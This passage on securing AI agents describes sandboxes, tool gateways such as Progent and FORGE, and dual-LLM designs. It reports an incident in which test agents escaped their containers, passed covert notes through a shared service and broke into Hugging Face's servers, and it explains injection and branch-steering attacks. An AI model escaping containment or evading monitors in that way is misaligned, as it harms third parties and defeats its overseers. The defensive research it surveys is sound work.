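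The agents did this while trying to solve the test, and nobody had planted instructions telling them to. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, might hold the answers. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of its production systems, ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

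OpenAI's technical report shows which layers failed. Each agent worked in a container, and separate controls governed the network. On July 9 two agents independently broke out of their containers and gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted their sandbox. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but the network controls blocked it, even though it controlled the machine. It reached the internet only by going through Artifactory, a service those controls allowed.

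Artifactory also undermined the separation between agents. OpenAI had meant most of them to work alone, but it had given them shared login details for Artifactory. Starting in May, agents in separate training runs used these to leave notes for each other, at first without exploiting any flaw. In Lampson's terms, Artifactory had become a storage channel. It also gave the agents a shared memory, so one agent could use what another had discovered.

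OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that there had been warnings. An internal team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May, and in early July the agents' heavy use caused Artifactory to fail. Staff found evidence of a break-in, rebuilt the service and blocked the routes they knew about, but the service was still a complicated, internet-connected program inside the boundary. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again through a different flaw.

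OpenAI already had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later experiments, it also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. That would make escapes much rarer because models would attack the sandbox less often, but it would not make the sandbox harder to break out of.

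### From stronger sandboxes to an offline web

After the incident, OpenAI paused the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then assessed them one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks for the latest models it intended to release.

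The new design requires high-risk code to run in a sandbox based on virtual machines. It places one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of computers, so breaking one should not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxed agents can reach. Its technical report says high-risk work must not have "direct or transitive" internet access. This closely resembles Lampson's transitivity rule and addresses the gap Artifactory left.

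Security on this scale takes a lot of computing power and can delay research. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring alone required about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covered. Many research projects remained paused while staff moved them into the new environments.

Even so, a model reached the web again on September 20, this time through a misconfigured DNS server, according to Kitson's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (2026). DNS is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks.

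In October OpenAI stopped giving its frontier models live internet access during training and replaced it with a stored copy of the web. *Securing our frontier model training environment* announces the change, which applies to research environments, not customer products. A request for a live page goes to an outside server and can carry data there, while a request to a stored copy can stay inside OpenAI's systems. But the copy contains only what someone has saved. Kitson reports that OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until it has stronger security, and that it considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing still need outside connections.

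OpenAI then instructed its most powerful models to break out of the new environment, and they processed hundreds of billions of tokens in the attempt. Some escaped from their virtual machines by combining several bugs. Others communicated between supposedly isolated machines, using a covert channel of the general kind Lampson described in 1973. OpenAI contributed security fixes to the Linux kernel, gVisor, Kata Containers and part of the container system Docker, and built new tools to detect covert communication.

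These tests led to repairs, but they can't show that no flaws remain. Anderson made the same objection to break-in tests in 1972. OpenAI says its monitoring currently catches every attempt to get around its security, but accepts that more capable models may find unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has also turned off live web access for its internal evaluations.

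## Tool gateways: checking each action against a rule

A sandbox can limit an agent's network traffic to the company's bank, but it can't easily enforce a rule like "pay only our regular suppliers, and never more than 500 dollars at a time." By the time the traffic leaves the sandbox, the recipient and the amount are encrypted. In a tool call they are still separate, named values, so a tool gateway can check them against the rule before the payment tool runs.

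### One call, step by step

Suppose a small company lets an agent pay its invoices. The payment tool takes a recipient and an amount. The policy allows a payment only if the recipient is on a list of suppliers and the amount is at most 500 dollars. Commercial gateways support such rules. A sample policy in *Understanding Cedar policies*, from the Amazon Web Services documentation, lets a user called John issue refunds of less than 500 dollars.

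When the model requests a payment, the gateway parses the request into the tool's name and its arguments. This takes some care because arguments can contain lists within lists. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gateway that extracts text from up to 32 levels of nesting and flags the call as suspicious if the nesting goes deeper.

The gateway then looks up the policy for this agent. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) points out that the gateway must get the agent's identity from the platform that runs the agent, not from the call. Otherwise an agent could escape its restrictions by giving a false identity.

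*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple procedure for checking a call. The gateway collects the rules for the requested tool and tries those that forbid calls before those that allow them. The first rule whose conditions match the call's arguments decides the outcome. If no rule matches, the gateway refuses the call.

Some gateways can also hold a call until a person decides whether to allow it. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the gateway refuses a held call if no one decides in time.

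After a refusal, the model receives a message in place of the tool's result. Progent's message gives the reason and tells the agent to try other tools or arguments. Millstone and colleagues return a failure with no reason. An explanation helps an agent that has made a mistake, but it can also show a hijacked agent which values to try next.

Finally, the gateway logs the decision. AEGIS signs each entry and links it to the previous one with a cryptographic fingerprint, so an auditor can detect later changes. The gateway in *Bounded Agents* (2026) refuses the action if it can't reach the log.

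Suppose a stationery firm called Northfield Paper is on the company's list. If the agent asks to pay Northfield 320 dollars, the payment goes through. If it asks to pay 740 dollars, the gateway blocks the payment because it is over the limit, and the agent can ask the owner what to do. Then a forged invoice arrives, charging 450 dollars in Northfield's name for paper that nobody ordered. The agent asks to pay it, and the gateway allows the payment because the supplier is on the list and the amount is under the limit. Nothing in the call distinguishes a forged invoice from a real one, so the gateway would have to check something else to catch it, such as the company's record of orders.

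A gateway that checked only the tool's name would let the agent pay anyone any amount. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks in which the agent uses a permitted tool but the attacker chooses one of its arguments.

### Progent: a policy for each task

The payment rule can stay the same from day to day, but other rules depend on the task. An assistant needs to send email when its owner says "email Alice an update", but not when the owner asks for a summary of unread mail. Progent therefore has a language model write a policy for each request, and ordinary software enforces the policy. Each rule in the policy names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as an exact value, a numerical limit or a text pattern.

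In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks the agent to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy-writing model proposes adding the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts to that name only. One of the recent emails contains a planted order to forward the inbox to a stranger. When the agent tries to do so, the gateway blocks the attempt because no rule allows the agent to send email. The agent then posts the summary.

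The planted order might also cause the policy-writing model to add permission to send email. To guard against this, Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that P already allows every call that P′ allows. Otherwise P′ is an expansion. Lowering the payment limit from 500 to 300 dollars is a narrowing, and adding a supplier is an expansion.

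The comparison uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that P′ allows and P refuses. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy immediately. Otherwise, the change needs approval from a person or a fixed setting. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only shrink, whatever the policy-writing model has read. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement.

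In tests by Shi and colleagues, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Utility stayed close to that of the unprotected agent on both benchmarks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was both the agent and the policy writer. Other experiments used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the AgentDojo rate fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent. All of these models are now old. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel, because no rule about necessary permissions would stop them.

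The headline figures provide little evidence about monotonic confinement, because Shi and colleagues set Progent to automatically approve every expansion, imitating a careless user. The low rates came from GPT-4o writing sensible policies, not from the solver's guarantee. Most of the benefit came from the initial policy, written before the agent had read anything, which brought the AgentDojo rate down to 2.5 percent without any updates. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

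Shi and colleagues also planted text urging the policy-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. Even with automatic approval, this raised the attack success rate only marginally. Progent also did well in a small independent test by Narisetty and colleagues. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may cause the update step to loosen the restrictions.

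### FORGE: rules that depend on earlier events

The agent could get around the company's payment limit by paying Northfield's 740-dollar bill in two instalments of 370, each of which would pass. To enforce a daily total, the gateway has to keep a record of earlier payments. It also needs a record of earlier events to enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before a purchase, and rules about what information has influenced an action.

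FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, keeps this memory as a graph. Every message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge connects an event to any later event that may depend on it. The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a language from database research in which rules derive new facts from known ones. One of FORGE's rules reads:

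`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

Under this rule, FORGE blocks action *a* if it sends something to an outsider, has been influenced by untrusted content, and may carry secret information. Other rules define the last two conditions recursively. For example, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event. Suppose an agent reads a document from an outside vendor, then a confidential file, then tries to email an outsider. The email depends on both files, so both labels reach it through the graph and FORGE blocks it. The same email would pass if the agent had read only a public document. A check on the email call alone could not distinguish these cases, because the tool and recipient are the same.

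Approval works in a similar way. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a group of agents that look up drug labels in a US government database to assess whether drugs are linked to particular health problems. Each agent was supposed to get a supervisor's approval before looking up labels, and approval for one session did not carry over to another. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every trial, though the trials took longer because agents had to go back and ask for approval.

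Besides complete mediation, FORGE's guarantee requires the graph to record the relevant events and dependencies faithfully. An unnecessary edge may cause a needless refusal, but a missing edge is worse because it may make a forbidden action look harmless.

Checking each action against a rule can greatly reduce how much useful work an agent completes. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues tested a GPT-4o agent with a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. Attacks succeeded 14.1 percent of the time. Adding a FORGE policy that checks whether the user asked for each effect, and where its target came from, reduced this to 0.9 percent. But the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack fell from 83.7 to 62.5 percent.

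Rules with memory have also reached commercial products. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules. Its example permits a sale of shares only if a matching approval came within the previous hour. Timing makes such rules easy to get wrong. In an AWS example reported by InfoQ (2026), an agent with a 5,000-dollar cap requests three 2,000-dollar transfers at once. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the last one. Checking may also slow down as the record of events grows, and the tools that analyse ordinary Cedar policies for mistakes don't work on rules with memory.

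### Gateways for the Model Context Protocol

A gateway is easier to install if agents and tools communicate in a standard way. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024. The software that runs the agent connects to a server, asks for a list of the server's tools, and can then call any tool by sending its name and arguments. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

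*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains that connecting a model to a server in the obvious way gives it every tool the server offers, which might include one that deletes every message in a mailbox. The US National Security Agency warns in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that agents can call new tools while running.

In the usual MCP gateway setup, described in *Mandato* (2026), the agent connects to the gateway as if it were the tool server, and the gateway connects to the real servers. Those servers accept connections only from the gateway's cryptographic identity, so the agent can't bypass it. Neither the agent nor the servers need new code. The gateway can also identify which agent made a request. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), a database behind an MCP server can identify only the server, so it can't apply different rules to different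 agents.

The version of the protocol released in July 2026 puts the name of the requested tool in a header, outside the message body, so a gateway can allow or refuse tools without reading the body. The arguments are still in the body, so the gateway would still have to parse it to apply the company's payment rule. The new version also removed sessions from the protocol, but a gateway enforcing a rule with memory needs some way to tell which calls belong together. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* requires the customer's software to generate a session identifier and attach it to every request. If the policy has rules with memory, requests without an identifier fail.

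A gateway doesn't necessarily check everything an agent does. Amazon's policy engine, generally available since March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026), applies only to tools. MCP servers can also offer ready-made prompts and "resources" such as files, and the gateway always allows requests for these. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because it can't check tools built into the agent. Developers can fix this by adding Progent to the agent's own code.

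### Hiding a tool or refusing its use

A gateway can remove forbidden tools from the list before the model receives it. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with telling the model which tools it may use. The study used 507 tools and 200 requests designed to tempt an agent into using another department's tools. One request, sent to an analytics agent, came from someone who claimed to be the chief financial officer and demanded an urgent refund.

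| Model | All tools visible, no instructions | All tools visible, list of permitted tools in the prompt | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The percentages are the share of requests for which the model chose a forbidden tool. They probably overstate the danger, because Uppala did not let the models decline to choose a tool. The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't select a tool from a list that doesn't include it. But the variation in the middle column shows how hard it is to predict whether a model will obey a written list.

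Hiding tools has mixed effects on ordinary work. Uppala also ran 140 legitimate requests in which the models could choose whether to use a tool. Compared with showing every tool and giving no instructions, hiding the forbidden ones raised Llama's success rate from 73.6 to 82.1 percent but lowered Qwen's from 59.3 to 48.6 percent. It can also be hard to decide which tools to hide. Palumbo and colleagues tested an AgentDojo defence in which a model uses the user's request to select the necessary tools. The defence reduced attack success from 14.1 to 3.1 percent, but task completion fell by about ten percentage points.

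A model can still call a hidden tool if it guesses the name or a planted instruction supplies it, so Uppala's gateway checks permission again when a call arrives. Hiding also can't enforce a rule about arguments. The company's agent needs the payment tool to pay Northfield 320 dollars, so the tool has to stay on the list even though the gateway will refuse many uses of it. Amazon's gateway lists a tool if the policy would permit some call to it, then decides on each call separately. The two measures work well together because hiding removes irrelevant choices, while refusal enforces the policy and leaves a record of the attempt.

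### AEGIS: scanning for known attacks

The payment policy allows only what it describes as acceptable, while AEGIS mainly looks for signs of danger. It compares the text in a call's arguments with 22 patterns typical of attacks, such as paths to password files or database commands that delete records, and then applies any policies the operator has set. It allows calls it rates as low or medium risk, blocks those that violate a policy, and holds the riskiest for a person to review. An attack that matches none of the patterns and breaks no policy may therefore pass.

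Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test set. It also wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2 percent. The median delay across 1,000 calls on a local installation was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a model usually takes to respond.

The delay is the most informative of these results. Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from documented techniques, in much the same categories that the patterns cover, and they acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything AEGIS might face, a perfect score would be compatible with missing about 6 percent of attacks, at the 95 percent confidence level. The false positive rate could be much higher for an agent that mostly queries databases, because all six errors came from one pattern that mistook ordinary database queries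 containing "or" for attacks.

Millstone and colleagues ran a larger test, with 3,621 trials, four models and some attacks that adapted to the gateway's responses. Their gateway restricts calls and removes protected data from results before the agent receives them. They counted a failure whenever protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent, but the share of requests that the agent fulfilled also fell, from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. In four cases, the agent worked out a protected value that the gateway had withheld, using other information, and included it in its answer.

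### When a refusal helps the agent succeed

Checks usually reduce the useful work an agent gets done, but they can also increase it. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied a customer service agent for a simulated airline in the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent has a written policy, but the airline's tools don't enforce it. For example, the cancellation tool will cancel a reservation even if the fare doesn't allow it. The benchmark scores each run by the final state of the airline's database, so one wrong cancellation can make the run fail. In the study, 78 percent of failures left the database wrong without producing an error message.

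Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that check a proposed change against the database before it happens. One blocks cancellations that the policy forbids. The others check baggage changes, block changes to the number of passengers, and require the agent to read a record before altering it. None of the four contains a language model. Each refusal includes a reason, so the agent can try something else.

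Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks five times with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model. The checks raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. A repeat with 15 new runs per task showed almost the same improvement, from 30.8 to 43.1 percent. In the original runs, the share of tasks the agent completed all five times rose from 8 to 26 percent. The gains were concentrated in the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, with no clear change in the rest. A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, but they did not repeat that experiment.

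Almost all of the benefit came from the cancellation check. All 161 of its refusals agreed with the correct solutions. The baggage check gave the same answer every time, but it was right in only 2 of 42 cases.

The benefit also depends on the tools. In the benchmark's online shop, the tools already reject many forbidden changes, and extra checks did not help. Success on eight tasks fell from 62.5 to 57.8 percent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Reddy and colleagues wrote the airline checks from the same policy that governs the test tasks and did not try them on new tasks. Some of the gain may have come from the explanations that accompany refusals.

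Palumbo and colleagues found a similar effect with newer models. Averaged over Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, FORGE raised success on the airline tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 percent, although Gemini's rate fell slightly. On the shop tasks, the average rose by only about one point. On AgentDojo, FORGE reduced the number of tasks completed. An airline agent that breaks the policy has usually failed its task anyway, so stopping it rarely turns a success into a failure and gives it another chance. Many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks require acting on information from emails and web pages, and a strict policy may block those actions.

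### Who writes the policy

A developer knows what each tool does and can test the rules before anyone relies on them. If the rules are fixed in advance, an email the agent reads can't change them. Palumbo and colleagues chose this approach for FORGE. But a developer doesn't know what users will ask for. Rules broad enough for every task give the agent powers it doesn't need, and narrow ones block legitimate work. Developers also make mistakes, as the baggage check shows, and they have more chances to do so in a long policy like the one in *Tether*.

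The user knows what the task is for. A company's owner, for example, may be the only person who knows that an unusual payment to a new supplier is intentional. When Shi and colleagues had a person review the initial policy and every expansion, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. But they assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who would never allow unlimited payments or approve a malicious address. Many users would be less careful, especially if the requests came often. Progent reduces the burden by asking only about expansions, which made up 6 percent of policy updates in the tests.

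No developer or user would write a policy for every request, but a model can write each one in seconds. A model can also translate an existing written policy into formal rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that does this, in which customers can write policies in plain language or directly in Cedar. A translation may leave out a condition or add one that wasn't there, so Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a basis in the original text.

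These policy authors can share the work if each has a different degree of authority. In the system by Millstone and colleagues, whoever is responsible for the data defines the maximum permissions for any agent, and the policy for a particular agent can only reduce them. Progent lets an organisation, a developer and a user each set permanent rules in order of priority, and the policy the model writes for a task can't permit anything those rules forbid. The company's owner could fix the list of suppliers and the 500-dollar limit, and a model could then restrict the agent further to the one invoice the owner has asked it to pay.

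The model's part is safest when the model works from the user's request alone, before any untrusted text arrives. Some requests don't contain enough information for that. If the user asks the agent to do whatever Alice's email says, nobody can write a complete policy until someone or something has read the email.

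## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Some model has to read the email, but a different model can choose the agent's actions. In the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed, the planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, while the reading model receives untrusted text and has no tools. Researchers usually call them the privileged model and the quarantined model. A controller between them, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and stores the results.

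### Summarizing an email, step by step

In Willison's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize their latest email.

1. The controller passes the request to the planning model.
2. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches and stores the email, but doesn't show it to the planning model.
4. The planning model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
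5. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the reading model, stores the answer as `$VAR2`, and tells the planning model only that the summary is ready.
6. The planning model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox. The reading model may try to follow it, but it can only produce text, which goes into `$VAR2`. The planning model, which could delete the mailbox, never receives the instruction. But the user still reads the summary, and Willison pointed out that an attacker might use it to persuade them to paste private data into a website.

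The controller must never pass the reading model's free text to the planning model. Willison allowed one exception, for when the reading model sorts a text into fixed categories. The controller can then pass on the answer after checking that it is one of those categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected it to be complicated to build and awkward to use, and a single mistake that let untrusted text through to the planning model would waste all the effort. Some later designs deliberately break his rule. In the "dual-LLM" defence that *ORBIT* (2026) describes, the reading model summarizes web pages and tool results, and the planning model then reads the summaries. This defence works only if the reading model leaves out the attacker's instructions.

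### Control-flow integrity

An agent's control flow is which actions it takes and in what order, and its data flow is the values that pass into those actions. In ordinary software, control-flow integrity means an attacker can't divert a program onto a path its security policy doesn't permit. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapt this idea to agents. They define a control-flow plan as a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools to call and in what order, given what earlier calls return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can only follow a plan that depends on trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions.

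The dual-LLM pattern achieves this because the planning model's choices depend only on its input, which contains the name `$VAR1` instead of the email's text. An attacker who rewrites the email therefore can't influence which calls the planning model requests. The reading model can't request any calls, and the controller makes only those the planning model requests. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states, in a computer-checked analysis of such agents, that an injection "can therefore add no call". This holds even if both models would obey any instruction they read.

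Costa and colleagues tested a strict version of this separation on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Their planning model received only variable names in place of tool results, and there was no reading model. An ordinary agent carried out 152 of the attackers' planted instructions, while the strict agent carried out none. But much of an assistant's work requires some model to read the results, and when no one was attacking, the strict agent completed about 46 percent of tasks, averaged over the four settings, compared with 84 percent for the ordinary agent.

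### The 2025 catalogue of design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) collects six patterns, including Willison's. All six follow the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so each pattern limits which tasks an agent can do.

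| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | The contents of those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | The answer about the attacker's own document |
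| Dual LLM | The planning model handles untrusted text only by variable name | The values in the variables |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models, and software runs it | The values that pass through the program |
| Context minimization | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The first step, such as a database query |

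The last pattern protects the system from its own user. A customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. If the system turns the customer's request into a database query and then deletes the request, the model that writes the quote never reads the customer's attempt to persuade it.

Map-reduce is a simple case of the dual-LLM pattern. An agent might use it to search many files for invoices. A malicious file can cause the agent to count it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the agent treats the other files. Code-then-execute is the extreme case of the dual-LLM pattern, because the planning model writes out the whole task as a program.

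Several patterns let the reading side pass a small, strictly formatted answer to the planning side. A yes-or-no answer leaves an attacker far less room than even a short name does, but it is hard to know how small an answer must be to be safe. For a coding agent that needs outside documentation, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a reading model convert the documentation into a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Willison (2025) wondered in a blog post whether even 30 characters might be enough for an inventive attacker.

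### When the plan is right and the address is wrong

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system, builds on the dual-LLM pattern. The paper that introduced it gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. Willison acknowledged that this example exposed a flaw in the pattern that he had not known about.

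The planning model writes a plan: find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document, and send it to that address. Nothing in the notes can change these steps. But the reading model has to get the address from the notes, and if an attacker has planted text there, the model may return the attacker's address. The controller then follows the plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

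The agent made only the calls in the plan, so it kept its control-flow integrity, but the attack worked through the data flow. The harm such an attack can do depends on which values come from untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The recipient is part of the trusted request, so a planted calendar entry could change what the message says but not who receives it. In Bob's case, the recipient comes from the file.

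A tool gateway with a list of permitted recipients would stop the document from going to a stranger. A more flexible solution is to label each value with its origin and check the label before sending, as CaMeL and FIDES do.

### When the plan depends on the data

Some tasks are impossible to plan without reading the data first. Costa and colleagues, who built FIDES, define the difference precisely. Let *D* be the set of all the states that the user's mailbox, files and other data might be in. For each state *d*, let *S(d)* be the set of action sequences that would complete the task. The task is data-independent if

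⋂ *S(d)* ≠ ∅, taken over every *d* in *D*,

which means that at least one sequence of actions works whatever the data contains. Otherwise the task is data-dependent.

The task "Summarize my top three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack" is data-independent. The agent reads three emails, has the reading model summarize them, and sends the result. The plan refers to the emails and the summary by variable name, so it is the same whatever the emails contain.

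The request "Check my top three emails for a meeting request, and if there is one, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent because the right actions depend on what the emails contain. The planning model needs only one bit of information to choose between them. In FIDES, it can query the reading model for a yes-or-no answer on whether the emails contain a meeting request, and it is allowed to read that answer. If the answer is yes, it has the reading model extract the details into a variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool. A malicious email can cause a false yes and an unwanted calendar entry, but a single bit cannot carry an instruction to do anything else.

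This solution works because the planning model can list the possibilities in advance. It can't do that for a request like "Do what today's to-do list says", since the list could contain any task. A designer can let the reading model choose from a menu of actions, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply, but the agent can't handle any item that isn't on the menu. If the planning model reads the list itself, anyone who can write to the list can give that model instructions.

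Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand, and their percentages imply that 20 are data-dependent. These include 2 of the 40 office tasks, 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

Long projects cause a related difficulty. A programmer may run the tests, study the errors and change course dozens of times. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that planning first suits such work poorly, because the agent must keep reading feedback and revising its strategy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) likewise criticises CaMeL and FIDES as too rigid because they build the split into their architecture.

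### Planning for a screen in advance

An agent that operates a computer through its screen normally takes a screenshot, clicks somewhere, and takes another screenshot to see what happened. It seems to need this feedback, which the dual-LLM pattern withholds from the planning model. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planning model could instead write the whole plan before any model had looked at the screen.

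The planning model writes one program with a branch for each situation it anticipates. When the program runs, a reading model that can interpret images describes the screen. Another query checks whether this description matches a prediction in the plan, such as "a website is open in the browser". The controller uses the result to select a branch, then asks the reading model where the correct button is and clicks it. The planning model receives none of these answers.

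The computer-use plans averaged 213 lines of code, 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 52 lines, 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo tasks. About half of the steps were fallbacks, which went unused on any given attempt. Only 9 percent of the branches in the computer-use plans depended solely on values within the plan, such as a counter, compared with 79 percent in the AgentDojo plans. The other branches in the computer-use plans depended on what the screen showed or whether an earlier click had worked.

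Foerster and colleagues used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real applications such as Chrome and LibreOffice. Without protection, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, solved 109 of the tasks that can be scored automatically. With Claude as the reading model in the new design, the agent solved 62 of those 109 (57 percent) within five attempts.

The protected agent solved only 31 of the 109 tasks on its first attempt, whereas the unprotected agent had solved all of them in one attempt each. Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one succeeded, and they are a poor option for tasks such as sending a payment. The unprotected agent was also limited to 15 steps per task. It solved 38 percent of the benchmark under that limit, counting 30 tasks that the benchmark marks as successes by default, but its published score with 50 steps is 58 percent. A comparison without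 the 15-step limit might therefore show a larger loss of performance. On the other hand, the 109 tasks leave out any that only the protected agent could solve.

Results for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model from 2025, depend on retries in the same way. Used alone, it solved 60 of the 339 automatically scored tasks. With a stronger model planning for it, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three attempts.

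The quality of the planning model mattered most. On one set of 60 tasks, three very different reading models solved between 39 and 41 within five attempts. When Foerster and colleagues compared nine planning models on 17 tasks, GPT-5, from August 2025, solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10, and the others solved between 4 and 6. Better planning models may therefore recover more of the lost performance without any change to the security design. Detailed advice on checking the screen and recovering from failed clicks also helped, raising the number of the 60 tasks solved within three attempts from 11 to 35.

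On the 17 tasks, with GPT-5 planning, the protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. The increase is modest because the planning model runs only once per attempt. A variant that planned one step at a time and sent the planning model the full history at each step used 29.6 times as many.

### Branch steering

A plan with 40 branches gives an attacker 40 decisions to influence. Nobody can add a step to the plan, but someone who controls part of a web page may be able to make the reading model misreport what is on the screen. The controller then selects a branch that the planning model wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. For example, a plan for using a browser usually includes a routine for dismissing pop-ups, and an advertisement that looks like a pop-up could lead the agent to click through to another website.

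Rules on tool calls offer little help here. A call to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at a given point on the screen might open a menu or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore left them out and tested two cross-checks on the reading model's answers. In the first, another model compared each answer with the underlying structure of the page. The second added a model from a different company, which also examined the screenshot.

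Neither check was reliable. The first flagged 6 of 10 attacks of one kind and raised false alarms on 4 of the 17 legitimate tasks. The second flagged 5 of 10 attacks of a more advanced kind and raised false alarms on 3 of the 17. Another attack, using subtly altered images, evaded the strongest combination of checks even when Foerster and colleagues set that combination to accept many false alarms. With both checks running, the agent used 6.57 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent.

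The fixed plan still limits what an attacker can achieve, because the agent cannot take an action that is not in the plan. A single false observation may send the agent to the wrong website or make the task fail. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a user who has asked for a payment, a moment when the agent is logged in, and at least two false answers that agree, one about the recipient and one about the confirmation button. To steal data, the attacker needs a plan that already reads something and then sends something.

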